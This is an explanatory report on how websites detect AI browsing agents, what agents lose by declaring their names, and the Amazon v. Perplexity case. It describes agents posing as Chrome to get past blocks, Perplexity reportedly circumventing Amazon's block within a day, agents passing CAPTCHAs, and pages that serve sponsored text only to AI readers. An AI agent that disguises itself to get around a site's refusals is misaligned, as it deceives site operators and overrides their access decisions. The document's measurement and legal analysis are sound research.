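Kang and colleagues used fewer visits but more kinds of evidence. They tested the open-source AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent made 30 visits to seven pages built to expose differences in how agents perceive a website. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel. On another, the answer buttons in a quiz had labels in the page's code that contradicted the visible text. Thirty people went through the same pages, and three traditional crawlers visited the site 30 times each.

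The classifier identified every agent and every person correctly, both from behaviour alone and from all the evidence combined. The crawlers don't run a page's scripts, so they left no mouse or keyboard data, but the classifier recognised them without error from their connections and headers.

The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents looked nearly the same at the network level. The classifier never identified Google's agent from connection settings or headers alone. It could tell the three agents apart fairly well by the timing of their requests, with scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and perfectly by their use of the mouse and keyboard.

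Fayolle and colleagues ran a third test in early 2026, with six agents and several older automation tools. They relied on technical traits and left out behaviour. The table gives the F1 scores from all three studies. The agents and sites differed between studies, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Evidence available to the classifier | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
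|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | – | 0.54 |
| Encryption and connection settings | – | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Request headers | – | 0.79 | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 0.85 | – |
| Browser and device traits | 0.82 | – | 0.93 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | 0.999 | 1.00 | – |
| Everything the study collected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Network evidence was weakest for agents running on a user's own machine, because they share the user's IP address and often the user's browser. Agents running in a company's data centre are easier to spot because thousands of their visits come from almost identical computers.

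### Why the scores may fall on real websites

The perfect scores depend partly on the test sites. In the Kang study, four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 of their visits. The classifier's data included the pages each visitor opened, so it could have learned to recognise agents partly by this habit, which wouldn't help on an ordinary website. Wang and colleagues checked for this sort of problem by training their classifier on two tasks and testing it on the third. When flight booking was left out of the training data, the classifier's score based on behaviour fell from 0.999 to 0.63.

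Adding the browser features brought that score back to 0.97. But those features largely identified the computers in the experiment, and all three tasks ran on the same computers. On the open web, Claude for Chrome runs on whatever laptop its user owns, so I expect the browser features to help much less.

Both classifiers also choose from a fixed list, so they have to label a new agent as one of the listed agents or as a person. The listed agents also keep changing. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during the Wang study, and Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of any agent. Even products of the same company can behave so differently that a site able to recognise one could easily miss the other. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a whole form field at once, with no pointer movement between clicks, while the Claude agent that Kang and colleagues tested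 moved the pointer across the page and entered text one character at a time.

Few of these agents were trying to look human. In the Kang study, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sent headers that identified their browser as "headless" Chrome, a version that runs without a visible window and isn't used by ordinary people. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents learn to imitate human typing and mouse movements, making the features now used to detect them less useful.

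Detection can also be too slow. FP-Agent needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, even with browser and behavioural evidence combined. In the Kang study, the score after three requests was only a little over 0.6, and by then a site may already have served the article it was meant to protect. Kang and colleagues suggest putting a harmless page in front of the valuable ones, which gives the site time to classify the visitor but also delays every human reader. An on-demand fetcher that takes a single page never types or scrolls, so the site has to recognise it from technical traits.

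### People who look like agents

A site that blocks disguised agents by their fingerprints will sometimes block a person, and the studies provide little evidence of how often. A classifier that makes no mistakes about 30 people could still have a true error rate of nearly 10% for similar people, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 30 people tested all used the researchers' laptop. The people in the Wang study were undergraduates at one university, and the human visits in the Fayolle study came from the researchers' own two Linux machines.

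Even a low error rate can affect many people, because most sites have far more human visitors than disguised agents. A shop might get a million visits, 20,000 of them from undeclared agents. If its filter blocks 99% of the agents' visits and wrongly blocks 1% of the visits by people, it would block 19,800 visits by agents and 9,800 by people. About a third of the blocked visits would then come from people.

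Detectors will probably mistake some people for agents more often than others. Someone who uses a screen reader may move through a page entirely by keyboard, leaving no mouse track. Dictation software can insert a sentence all at once, and a password manager fills in a form faster than anyone can type. These were among the traits that identified agents in the experiments. Neither FP-Agent nor the Kang study reports a test with people who use such tools.

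A site can reduce the harm by setting a challenge instead of refusing the visitor, as Cloudflare recommends to customers who don't want to block traffic. But challenges have become less reliable. In the Fayolle study, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Sonnet 4.5, passed every defence tested, including two CAPTCHA systems and Cloudflare's free tools. A challenge that stops these agents may also stop some people.

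### What fingerprinting costs other visitors

Site operators don't know in advance which visitors are agents, so they have to collect the evidence from everyone. The script in the Kang study recorded keystrokes, clicks and scrolling, and sampled the mouse's position about 60 times a second. An ordinary reader would see no obvious sign of this.

The same evidence can identify people. The 56 students in the Wang study produced 57 different browser fingerprints. A site can use a fingerprint to recognise a returning visitor without storing anything on their computer, so deleting cookies doesn't prevent this. Behaviour can identify people too. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study of more than 150,000 people by Crichton and colleagues, which found that users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session, about as long as FP-Agent needs to give its best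 results.

The risk grows when an intermediary does the fingerprinting. Cloudflare served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to a W3Techs figure in the Fayolle paper. A company with that reach could in principle follow one person across a large part of the web. Sites can limit the danger by keeping only the classifier's result and deleting the recordings, but visitors can't check that they do.

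Visitors who try to protect their privacy may attract more suspicion. A browser designed for privacy might report a false time zone or a standard screen size so that its user blends in with others. Skyvern reported a time zone and screen size that didn't match its computer's, and Wang and colleagues found that this helped distinguish it from the other agents.

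## What an honest name costs: a 2026 measurement

According to Cloudflare, Perplexity regained access to blocked pages by posing as Chrome, but this evidence covers only one company and a few test sites. To find out how much access AI agents lose across the web by giving their names, Chen and colleagues ran a test similar to Vivaldi's misspelling test on thousands of popular sites in October 2026. They requested the same pages repeatedly, changing only the name.

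### Eighteen requests for every page

The researchers built a client that could send any of 16 identities. One was Chrome's ordinary user-agent string. The others included three on-demand fetchers, five AI crawlers, Googlebot, Firefox, and a made-up research bot. The network address and other headers stayed the same, and the client copied Chrome's encryption settings whatever name it sent. If a site served "Chrome" but refused "ChatGPT-User", the name was almost certainly the reason.

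Pages also fail or change by themselves, so the client requested each page as Chrome three times to provide a baseline. It made one Chrome request first, one last, and one at a random point among the requests for the other 15 identities, which it sent in random order. The 18 requests took a minute or two. A refusal counted only if all three Chrome requests succeeded. Refusals included error codes, CAPTCHAs, block pages and requests that got no reply within 25 seconds.

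The sites came from the top 10,000 domains on Tranco, a popularity ranking that web researchers often use. Many don't host ordinary websites, and 6,648 returned a page to Chrome. After merging duplicates, such as 137 national domains of one search engine, the team had 4,705 sites with usable results. It tested each site's homepage and up to two other pages from a campus network, and counted a site as refusing an identity if any of those pages refused it.

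| Name the client gave | Sites that refused it | Sites that served different content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the request at a random point) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Made-up research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| HeadlessChrome | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests | 23.1% | 2.6% |
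| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The refusals were not flukes. When the researchers went back four to five days later, 98.6% of those for AI names happened again.

The Firefox row shows that changing the string doesn't by itself cause refusals. Sites refused the made-up bot, which was openly labelled as a bot, about a quarter as often as ChatGPT-User, so most of the refusals depended on a name the site or its filter recognised. The name didn't have to belong to an AI company, since Googlebot did no better than ChatGPT-User, and python-requests, the default name of a popular programming library, did slightly worse.

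How a site treats an unfamiliar bot depends heavily on which intermediary it uses. Behind Cloudflare, only 0.9% of sites refused the made-up bot, but 27% refused ChatGPT-User. Behind Akamai, the figures were 32% and 45%. Cloudflare's filters seem to have rules for particular names, while Akamai's seem more likely to block bots in general.

Less popular sites refused the on-demand fetchers less often. In a sample of 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, 8% to 11% refused them, though about 20% still refused GPTBot. The figures for the top 10,000 therefore overstate how often an assistant that mostly reads less popular sites would be refused.

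### Refusals that robots.txt doesn't mention

An operator cannot reliably tell from robots.txt which sites will refuse its fetcher. Sites whose robots.txt did not disallow the fetcher accounted for 88% of the refusals of on-demand fetchers. And 62% of the sites that did disallow a fetcher served it anyway, so the rule worked only if the fetcher obeyed it.

News publishers may be more consistent. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues earlier requested the homepages of 2,863 reputable news sites under two Anthropic names, and 24.8% refused ClaudeBot. Of the 486 sites that refused both names, 47% also barred both in robots.txt. The two studies aren't strictly comparable. The news study tested crawler names, which publishers have more reason to bar. It also used a custom bot name as its baseline, which excluded sites that refuse every unfamiliar bot.

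Some of these refusals may be accidental, since a site owner can turn on a bot filter to stop credential theft or overload without thinking about AI assistants. The measurements don't show how many of these owners would object if they knew the filter was blocking assistants.

### The spoofing dividend

Chen and colleagues call the access that an agent could regain by posing as a browser the spoofing dividend. It is the share of refusals met by a declared agent that disappear when the same client claims to be a browser:

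```
spoofing dividend =  refusals that disappear when the client says "Chrome"
                     -----------------------------------------------------
                           all refusals under the declared name
```

Of the sites that refused an agent declaring an AI name, 61% would have served it as "Chrome" from the campus network, and 69% from a home internet line.

The other 39 sites refused the client under either name. The client used for these figures was a simple program that didn't run a page's scripts, and some sites block anything that isn't a full browser. About one site in ten refused it even when it identified itself as Chrome.

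The team repeated the test on 1,028 sites with a full copy of Chromium, again changing only the name. All of these sites served the browser as Chrome, but 19.3% refused it under the name ChatGPT-User, 16.6% under Perplexity-User, and 24.8% under GPTBot. The dividend here is therefore 100% by definition. Agents in a user's own browser have the most to gain from leaving out their names, because they already have everything else a site checks for in a browser.

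### What Anthropic's real fetcher received

In these tests, the client that declared itself as ChatGPT-User was not ChatGPT-User, and a site could detect this by comparing the client's IP address with OpenAI's published list. The tests therefore measured what happens to an agent that uses a well-known name without proof. The researchers could not send requests from OpenAI's or Anthropic's addresses themselves, so they asked Anthropic's product to fetch pages for them.

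They first pointed the product at their own server, which confirmed that the requests carried the Claude-User name and came from Anthropic's published range. They then gave it 180 pages that had refused their own unverified requests under that name. Anthropic's fetcher received 77% of the pages. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or some other opt-out, and sites blocked it on only 2%. The rest ended in errors.

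Most of the pages that turned away "Claude-User" were rejecting an unproven use of the name rather than Claude-User itself, much as sites have long rejected false Googlebots. If the 77% held for whole sites, the 17.7% refusal rate for Claude-User would fall to about 4%, and some of the remaining refusals would come from Anthropic's own decision to respect an opt-out.

Anthropic's fetcher differs from the researchers' client in both software and address, so the address may not explain the whole improvement. Nobody has run the same check on OpenAI's or Perplexity's fetchers, and Anthropic's may be better behaved or easier for the filters to recognize. But only 2% of the pages blocked it, so it's unlikely that these sites were determined to keep Claude out.

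A large company that publishes its own addresses therefore loses little by naming its agents honestly. Smaller operators without their own address ranges can lose a lot. People who build on open-source tools may also leave the default name in place, in which case sites treat their agents like python-requests or HeadlessChrome in the table. Large companies have the same problem when their agents run on users' computers. If Claude for Chrome identified itself from someone's home connection, a site checking Anthropic's address list would take it for an impostor. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests to solve this problem.

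### A newcomer using its own name

Of the bots in the cloaking study, the made-up one is closest to an honest newcomer. Its refusal rate of 5.7% suggests that a bot is refused much less often for using an unfamiliar name than for using a famous one it can't prove. A benchmark of online merchants from the same autumn is less encouraging.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) used a research probe whose user-agent string gave its own name and linked to the company running it. The sample was 555 merchant sites whose owners two payment processors had publicly named as clients. On 30 September 2026, the probe requested each homepage twice, once with a simple program and once with a headless browser. It solved no CAPTCHAs and never retried under another name.

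At 105 sites, or 18.9%, neither version could read the homepage. The rate was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for travel companies, though the sample included only 35 travel companies. These figures include timeouts and empty pages. Only 76 sites, or 13.7%, actively challenged or refused both versions.

The probe's 18.9% is better compared with the made-up bot's rate than with the similar one-in-five rate for ChatGPT-User, because the probe's name was also new. The kind of site explains part of the gap between the probe and the made-up bot. In the cloaking study, 12% of shops and 18% of travel sites refused the made-up bot. The software probably matters too, because the made-up bot copied Chrome's encryption settings, while the merchant probe did not try to hide that it was automated.

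The researchers also examined four large merchants in detail. Three blocked the declared probe from their offer pages. All three let in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant was operating on a person's own device, with the person approving each step. That browser sent its usual user-agent string, which didn't mention the assistant.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the probe lost access because it declared itself. The assistant's browser differed from the probe in much more than its name, and the survey of 555 sites included no undeclared request for comparison. Some sites may have refused any automated client, or any visitor from the Canadian network the researchers used. The cloaking study has the control that the merchant benchmark lacks, but only the benchmark's visitor identified itself truthfully.

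At 63 of the 555 sites, the server refused the request for robots.txt itself, so an agent trying to follow the site's rules could not read them. The standard allows a crawler to proceed in that case as if the file did not exist.

### Pages that only agents receive

A site can also let a declared agent in but show it a different page from the one people see, which is called cloaking. When sites did this to search engines, people could notice the difference when they clicked on a result. Users of an AI assistant may see only its answer, so they may not notice.

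Ordinary pages vary so much that cloaking is hard to measure. If the researchers had counted every difference in text, they would have flagged 7.2% of sites for treating Chrome differently from Chrome. They instead split each page's main text into overlapping runs of five words. The distance between two copies is one minus the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both. They then subtracted the page's natural variation:

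```
displacement = distance from the agent's copy to the nearer Chrome copy
               − distance between the first and last Chrome copies
```

Suppose rotating headlines make the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10, and the agent's copy differs from the nearer one by 0.40. The displacement is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, well over the threshold of 0.05. As a second measure, the researchers looked for sentences in the agent's copy that appeared in neither Chrome copy. On test pages they had altered themselves, the two measures together caught 97% of the changes.

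About 3% to 5% of real sites served altered content to AI names, but 2.9% also did so for the made-up bot, so most of the differences were not specific to AI. Often the agent got a shorter page, or one prepared for clients that don't run scripts.

The team reviewed the suspicious passages by hand and found text addressed to AI systems, and missing from the browser's version, on only four sites. Two offered documentation for coding agents, and one had an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to every client with an AI name, but not in the page it sent to browsers and "Googlebot".

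The researchers don't name the publisher in their results, but they link the case to public reports about Time magazine. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that in June 2026 Time began converting its pages into plain-text versions that are easier for AI systems to read. The advertising company Mobian generates ads written as questions and answers about a brand, and Time puts them in the plain-text pages. Mobian later asks AI search engines the same questions to see whether the brand has become more visible. Ally Bank was one of the first buyers.

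Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, said of the purpose, "Maybe it's more important to influence the agent than even the human." Each advertisement has a "sponsored content" label at the top that the agent can read, but whether the user learns that the content is sponsored depends on the agent's answer. In August, Perplexity called these advertisements deceptive and said it had blocked them from influencing its search index, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'*.

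An agent posing as Chrome would have received the article without the advertisement. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search services also fetch each page as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This would protect users, but the agent would have to conceal its name in one of the two requests, and a site that bans undeclared agents could fairly object.

### When a disguise pays

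An operator that cares only about its own gains and losses should disguise its agent when

```
V > p × L
```

where V is the value of the access it regains, p is the chance of detection, and L is the loss if that happens. The loss might be a lawsuit, bad publicity, or removal from an intermediary's list of trusted bots, as happened to Perplexity.

The full-browser test gives a starting point for estimating V. Of 1,000 sites that serve a browser, about 193 refuse it once it declares ChatGPT-User, and leaving out the name regains all 193. The other inputs are invented. If each site is worth $10 a year to the operator, V is $1,930. If detection would cost the operator $20,000, the disguise is profitable as long as the yearly chance of detection is below $1,930 ÷ $20,000, or about 9.7%.

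A start-up with only $2,000 to lose would profit from misidentifying its agent unless the chance of detection were at least 96.5%. Large operators have more to lose, but they usually also have more users, which raises V.

If the operator could prove its agent's name, and verification opened 77% of the refusing sites, as it did for Anthropic's fetcher on refused pages, only about 44 of the 193 would still refuse. The disguise would then be worth $440, and it would pay only if the chance of detection were under 2.2%. That threshold is only illustrative, because the 77% comes from a different agent and a different kind of test. Still, verification weakens the motive for disguise even if detection doesn't improve.

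V also depends on what the agent does. In the main test, travel sites refused the on-demand fetchers 37% of the time and software sites 11.5%, so a holiday-booking agent has much more to gain than a coding assistant. Losing a page also matters a good deal to the user. Chen and colleagues had six language models answer questions both from the page a browser got and from the refusal an agent got. The refusal materially changed the answer more often than ordinary variation did, by 83 to 100 percentage points depending on the model.

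The value of p depends on someone connecting the visits to the operator and then acting on it, not just on a filter noticing something odd about one visit. Cloudflare set up new domains to do this with Perplexity, and most site owners won't go to that trouble.

The inequality leaves out losses to anyone but the operator, such as the extra CAPTCHAs people face when disguised agents make sites suspicious. It also treats all 193 refusals alike, although some come from site owners who have deliberately chosen to keep the agent out. Chen and colleagues explicitly present the dividend as a burden that verification should remove, not as advice to pose as a browser.

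### Borrowing a trusted name

An impostor that calls itself ChatGPT-User or Googlebot instead wants the treatment that a site reserves for the real one. The table suggests that this usually does the impostor more harm than good. When "Googlebot" came from an unlisted address, 21.6% of sites refused it, far more than refused "Chrome".

Falsely using a trusted bot's name can still work on sites that exempt that name from a CAPTCHA or firewall rule without checking the IP address. It also makes a crude scraper's bot-like behavior less suspicious than it would be under a browser's name. An anonymous scraper has no reputation to lose, so even a small gain is enough to make the false name worthwhile.

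PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026) reports a test in which DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, sent requests that falsely claimed to come from an AI assistant to 698,214 sites. Nearly 80% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged them. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) calls a false name "effectively a free pass" at most sites. However, a site with no rules about AI agents would have let the request in under any name, so the test doesn't show how many sites give a visitor more access for claiming to be an AI assistant than for claiming to be Chrome.

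Some impostors look for passwords and access keys instead of articles. *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (2026), by the security company GreyNoise, describes scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers while searching for files that might contain these credentials. Six of the names came from the same 824 addresses between 28 July and 23 August, and none of those addresses was in the ranges that the real operators publish. The false ClaudeBot string matched Anthropic's exactly.

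The people running these scanners don't seem to have chosen names with much care. The same software used more than 1,500 user-agent strings over 90 days, most of them belonging to ordinary browsers. In 263,849 sessions it used the name Google-Extended, which publishers put in robots.txt to opt out of AI training. No Google crawler sends that name, so a site can reject requests that use it without looking up the IP address.

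Estimates of how much AI traffic is false vary widely. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, studied requests made under the names of 16 AI crawlers and fetchers over two weeks in July 2025. Its report, *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), judged 5.7% of them to be false. For ChatGPT-User, the share was about one in six, or two million false requests a day against ten million real ones. DataDome counted 7.9 million false ChatGPT-User requests in early 2026, and 16.4 million false requests under the name of Meta's training crawler. But the highest rate it found for any agent was 2.4%, for PerplexityBot, so its rate for ChatGPT-User was well below HUMAN Security's.

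Different customers and dates could account for some of the difference. The share of false requests can also be very high on a small, new site because few real agents visit. Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* describes one such site, whose owner found that 27 of 33 requests naming an AI assistant were false, as were 692 of 799 naming Googlebot. He warns readers not to generalise from two weeks of his logs.

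Deciding what counts as false is a bigger difficulty. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied four weeks of logs from their site, which publishes summaries of YouTube videos. Cloudflare had marked each request as verified or unverified. The researchers also checked whether the unverified requests came from networks that the named company owns or is known to use.

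| Name | Unverified | Unverified and from an unexpected network |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| Googlebot | 45.3% | 1.4% |
| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| Perplexity-User | 100% | 99.1% |

Unverified requests aren't necessarily fake. Half of this site's ChatGPT-User traffic was unverified, but those requests matched the verified ones almost one to one, day after day. Watanabe and Nakayashiki think most were probably second log entries for the same fetches, though they don't know what caused them.

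This makes HUMAN Security's one-in-six figure look less certain. Almost all the ChatGPT-User traffic it called false came from the same Microsoft cloud network as the real traffic, and an incomplete address list could make genuine requests look false. HUMAN Security has one good piece of evidence against that explanation. Genuine requests from unlisted addresses should have risen and fallen as the verified traffic did, but the traffic it called false stayed near two million requests a day.

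*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) judges bots by network alone. If at least 90% of a bot's traffic comes from one network, it treats requests under that name from other networks as probably false. This avoids flagging real bots with unlisted addresses, but it misses an impostor that rents a machine from the same cloud company. Neither method helped with Perplexity-User on the YouTube summary site. Nearly all the requests came from unexpected networks, and Watanabe and Nakayashiki couldn't tell whether they were from Perplexity's agents running elsewhere or other clients using the name.

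## Amazon v. Perplexity: must an agent say what it is?

Comet, Perplexity's browser, has an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon wants the assistant to identify itself and to stay off the site if Amazon refuses it access. Perplexity has declined both demands, and Amazon sued in November 2025. The case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on how anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

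### From the first warning to the amended complaint

Amazon says it told Perplexity's executives at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 that their agents could not covertly enter its store, according to Press Gazette. In August 2025 Amazon blocked Comet's assistant, and it says Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the block. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and then sued in a federal court in northern California. The complaint alleges that Perplexity "purposely configured" Comet to make the assistant look like a person shopping in Google Chrome.

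Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law, both computer-crime statutes that also let victims bring civil claims. It asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the assistant out while the case went on, and Judge Maxine Chesney granted one on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. She also called it a close question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

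The injunction never took effect, because appeals judges suspended it while they considered Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026). On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court (No. 26-1444). On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter their secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

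Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, cites Perplexity's own servers as evidence, and relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

### What passes between Comet, Perplexity and Amazon

The Ninth Circuit took its clearest description of Comet from an amicus brief, which is an argument from someone who isn't a party to the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, filed the brief with Mozilla and three other organisations. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) divides Comet into a browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers.

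Suppose a customer asks the assistant to find some batteries on Amazon:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as Chrome would.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers along with the customer's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next, such as opening a product page, and send instructions back.
4. The assistant carries them out in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

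Every request that reaches Amazon therefore comes from the customer's own computer. The customer's password also stays on that computer, according to the brief. After the customer logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer on later visits, and Comet stores it just as Chrome or Firefox does. Comet can access private details such as past orders only if they appear on a page that the customer or the assistant has opened. A screenshot of that page could carry them to Perplexity.

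Perplexity's servers choose where the assistant clicks, then, but never contact Amazon's servers themselves. Amazon stressed the choosing and Perplexity the lack of contact.

### Why the court held that the user "accesses" Amazon

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorised access, and obtained information by doing so. It also has to show at least $5,000 of losses within a year. The outcome of the appeal depended on the word "accessed".

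The panel started from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that treats access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, and the panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entry. The assistant could not be the one who entered either, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. "Whoever" covers people and companies, and the panel considered the assistant a tool. The panel therefore concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the tool's help.

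Since Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, the panel didn't have to decide whether Amazon's refusal overrode the customer's permission or whether the assistant should have identified itself. However, SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) treats Perplexity's refusal to send an identifying user-agent string as central to the dispute.

Even if the assistant is a tool, there is still the question of whether the customer or Perplexity is using it. The customer sets the task, but Perplexity's servers direct the steps. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung offered a description that favoured Amazon, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters. According to Stockopedia, he said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy".

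Earlier cases didn't settle the matter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for using Facebook members' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the members had given permission. Perplexity's position seems similar, but the panel pointed out that the earlier decision was mostly about authorisation, and Cooley adds that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without going through a user's machine. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. Comet's assistant does more than collect data, so it falls somewhere between the two cases.

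The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, its customers might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress wanted to expose people to criminal charges for using a browser.

The California claim failed for the same reason, but the reasoning seems weaker here. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that California's definition of access includes causing input to a computer's processing functions, and that the law also covers a person who causes unauthorised access. Perplexity's servers choose the clicks that produce the input. The panel answered that the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person is the user.

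Amazon also had trouble proving that it needed an injunction. It argued that the assistant might not pick the best product or price, but the judges thought customers would blame the assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The judges also found Amazon's evidence about cybersecurity limited.

### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction, so the judges were deciding who will probably win on the evidence so far. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They limited their holding to access under the two statutes, and to the assistant's dealings with Amazon. Perplexity could still be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and inducing someone to break a contract. In a footnote, the judges add that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

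Other agents may get a different result. According to Cooley, a company might "access" a site if its own servers contacted the site directly, or if it had more control over the agent. A hosted browsing agent contacts the site directly because it runs on its operator's machines. The same request for batteries could therefore count as access by the customer in Comet but as access by the company in a hosted agent. For the same reason, the accusation in Amazon's amended complaint could remove the factual basis for the ruling, if it concerns how Perplexity's servers communicate with Amazon's and Amazon can prove it.

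Lawyers already base advice on this distinction. Wilson Sonsini recommends that operators avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use, and Ropes & Gray similarly discusses keeping the user's device as the point of contact. This gives operators a legal reason to move agents onto users' computers, where sites have the most trouble recognising them. The ruling offers less protection to companies that run their agents from published addresses, even though those companies are much easier to hold to account.

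### Perplexity: the user's agent has the user's rights

Perplexity's position can be set out in four steps:

1. Customers may enter their own Amazon accounts and may use software to do so.
2. The assistant acts on a customer's instructions, through the customer's browser.
3. It therefore has the customer's rights, and Amazon should treat its visits as the customer's.
4. If the assistant gave its name, Amazon would use the name to block a rival to its own AI tools and advertising.

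Perplexity argued that customers may use software to shop, just as they use Safari to fill in their address and payment details at checkout, and that no one thinks Apple has accessed the store when they do. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The panel didn't choose between these analogies. The Safari example shows that some automation is acceptable, but Safari doesn't choose which product to buy, as an agent can.

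The claim that the customer's rights pass to the assistant is more contentious. News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group that supported Amazon, argued that users cannot "pass along" access to password-protected areas once the site owner has told the third party to stay out. On this view, customers may use their accounts but cannot let others in. The counterargument is that if the assistant is only the customer's tool, no one else is gaining access. The Ninth Circuit took roughly that view of the CFAA.

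Even if the assistant has all the customer's rights, it may still have to identify itself. Someone with a power of attorney can run another person's bank account, but the bank can ask who they are and see the document. Perplexity's argument for not identifying its assistant therefore depends mostly on what Amazon would do with that information.

Perplexity has good evidence on that point. Amazon said openly that an identifying string would allow it to block the assistant. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity, in its brief, accused Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. In its own brief, the EFF adds that companies have used the CFAA against comparison-shopping services for decades, and its examples include Southwest Airlines and Ryanair. Browser makers had a similar reason for using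 other browsers' names, since they could lose access to pages when they used their own.

A commercial motive doesn't make Amazon's refusal unlawful, though, because shops are generally free to choose their business partners. Whether a retailer of Amazon's size may exclude other companies' shopping agents is a question for competition law, and Amazon's hacking claims are a poor way to answer it.

### Amazon: a shop needs to know who is acting

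Amazon starts from the risks to its customers and arrives at a duty for agents:

1. An agent inside a customer's account can make mistakes, expose personal data or fall victim to an attack.
2. To protect the customer and assign blame, Amazon needs to know whether the customer or the agent acted.
3. Comet prevents this by making the agent look like a person using Chrome.
4. A company that makes purchases for customers should therefore operate openly and respect the shop's decision about whether to take part.

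The point about blame is the most persuasive. If the assistant orders ten blenders instead of one, Amazon's records show a customer ordering ten blenders in Chrome. If the customer then wants a refund, Amazon can't tell whether to accept the loss, pursue Perplexity or suspect the customer of lying. If the assistant identified itself truthfully, Amazon would know to ask Perplexity for its records, which would be useful even if Amazon never blocked anyone. Identification alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because the customer might really have asked for ten.

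An agent's name is less useful for security. A careless agent doesn't become safer by giving its name, and a thief's agent would give a false name or none. Amazon could use the name to apply extra checks to risky actions, such as changing a delivery address, but it would have to assume that any customer who gave no agent's name was human.

Amazon's spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which do the same with airlines. Those companies usually act as businesses in their own right, whereas Comet uses the customer's account, so one could equally compare it to a relative the customer has asked to place an order. Most shops would want to know if a courier company was placing thousands of orders, but few would care if a relative placed one.

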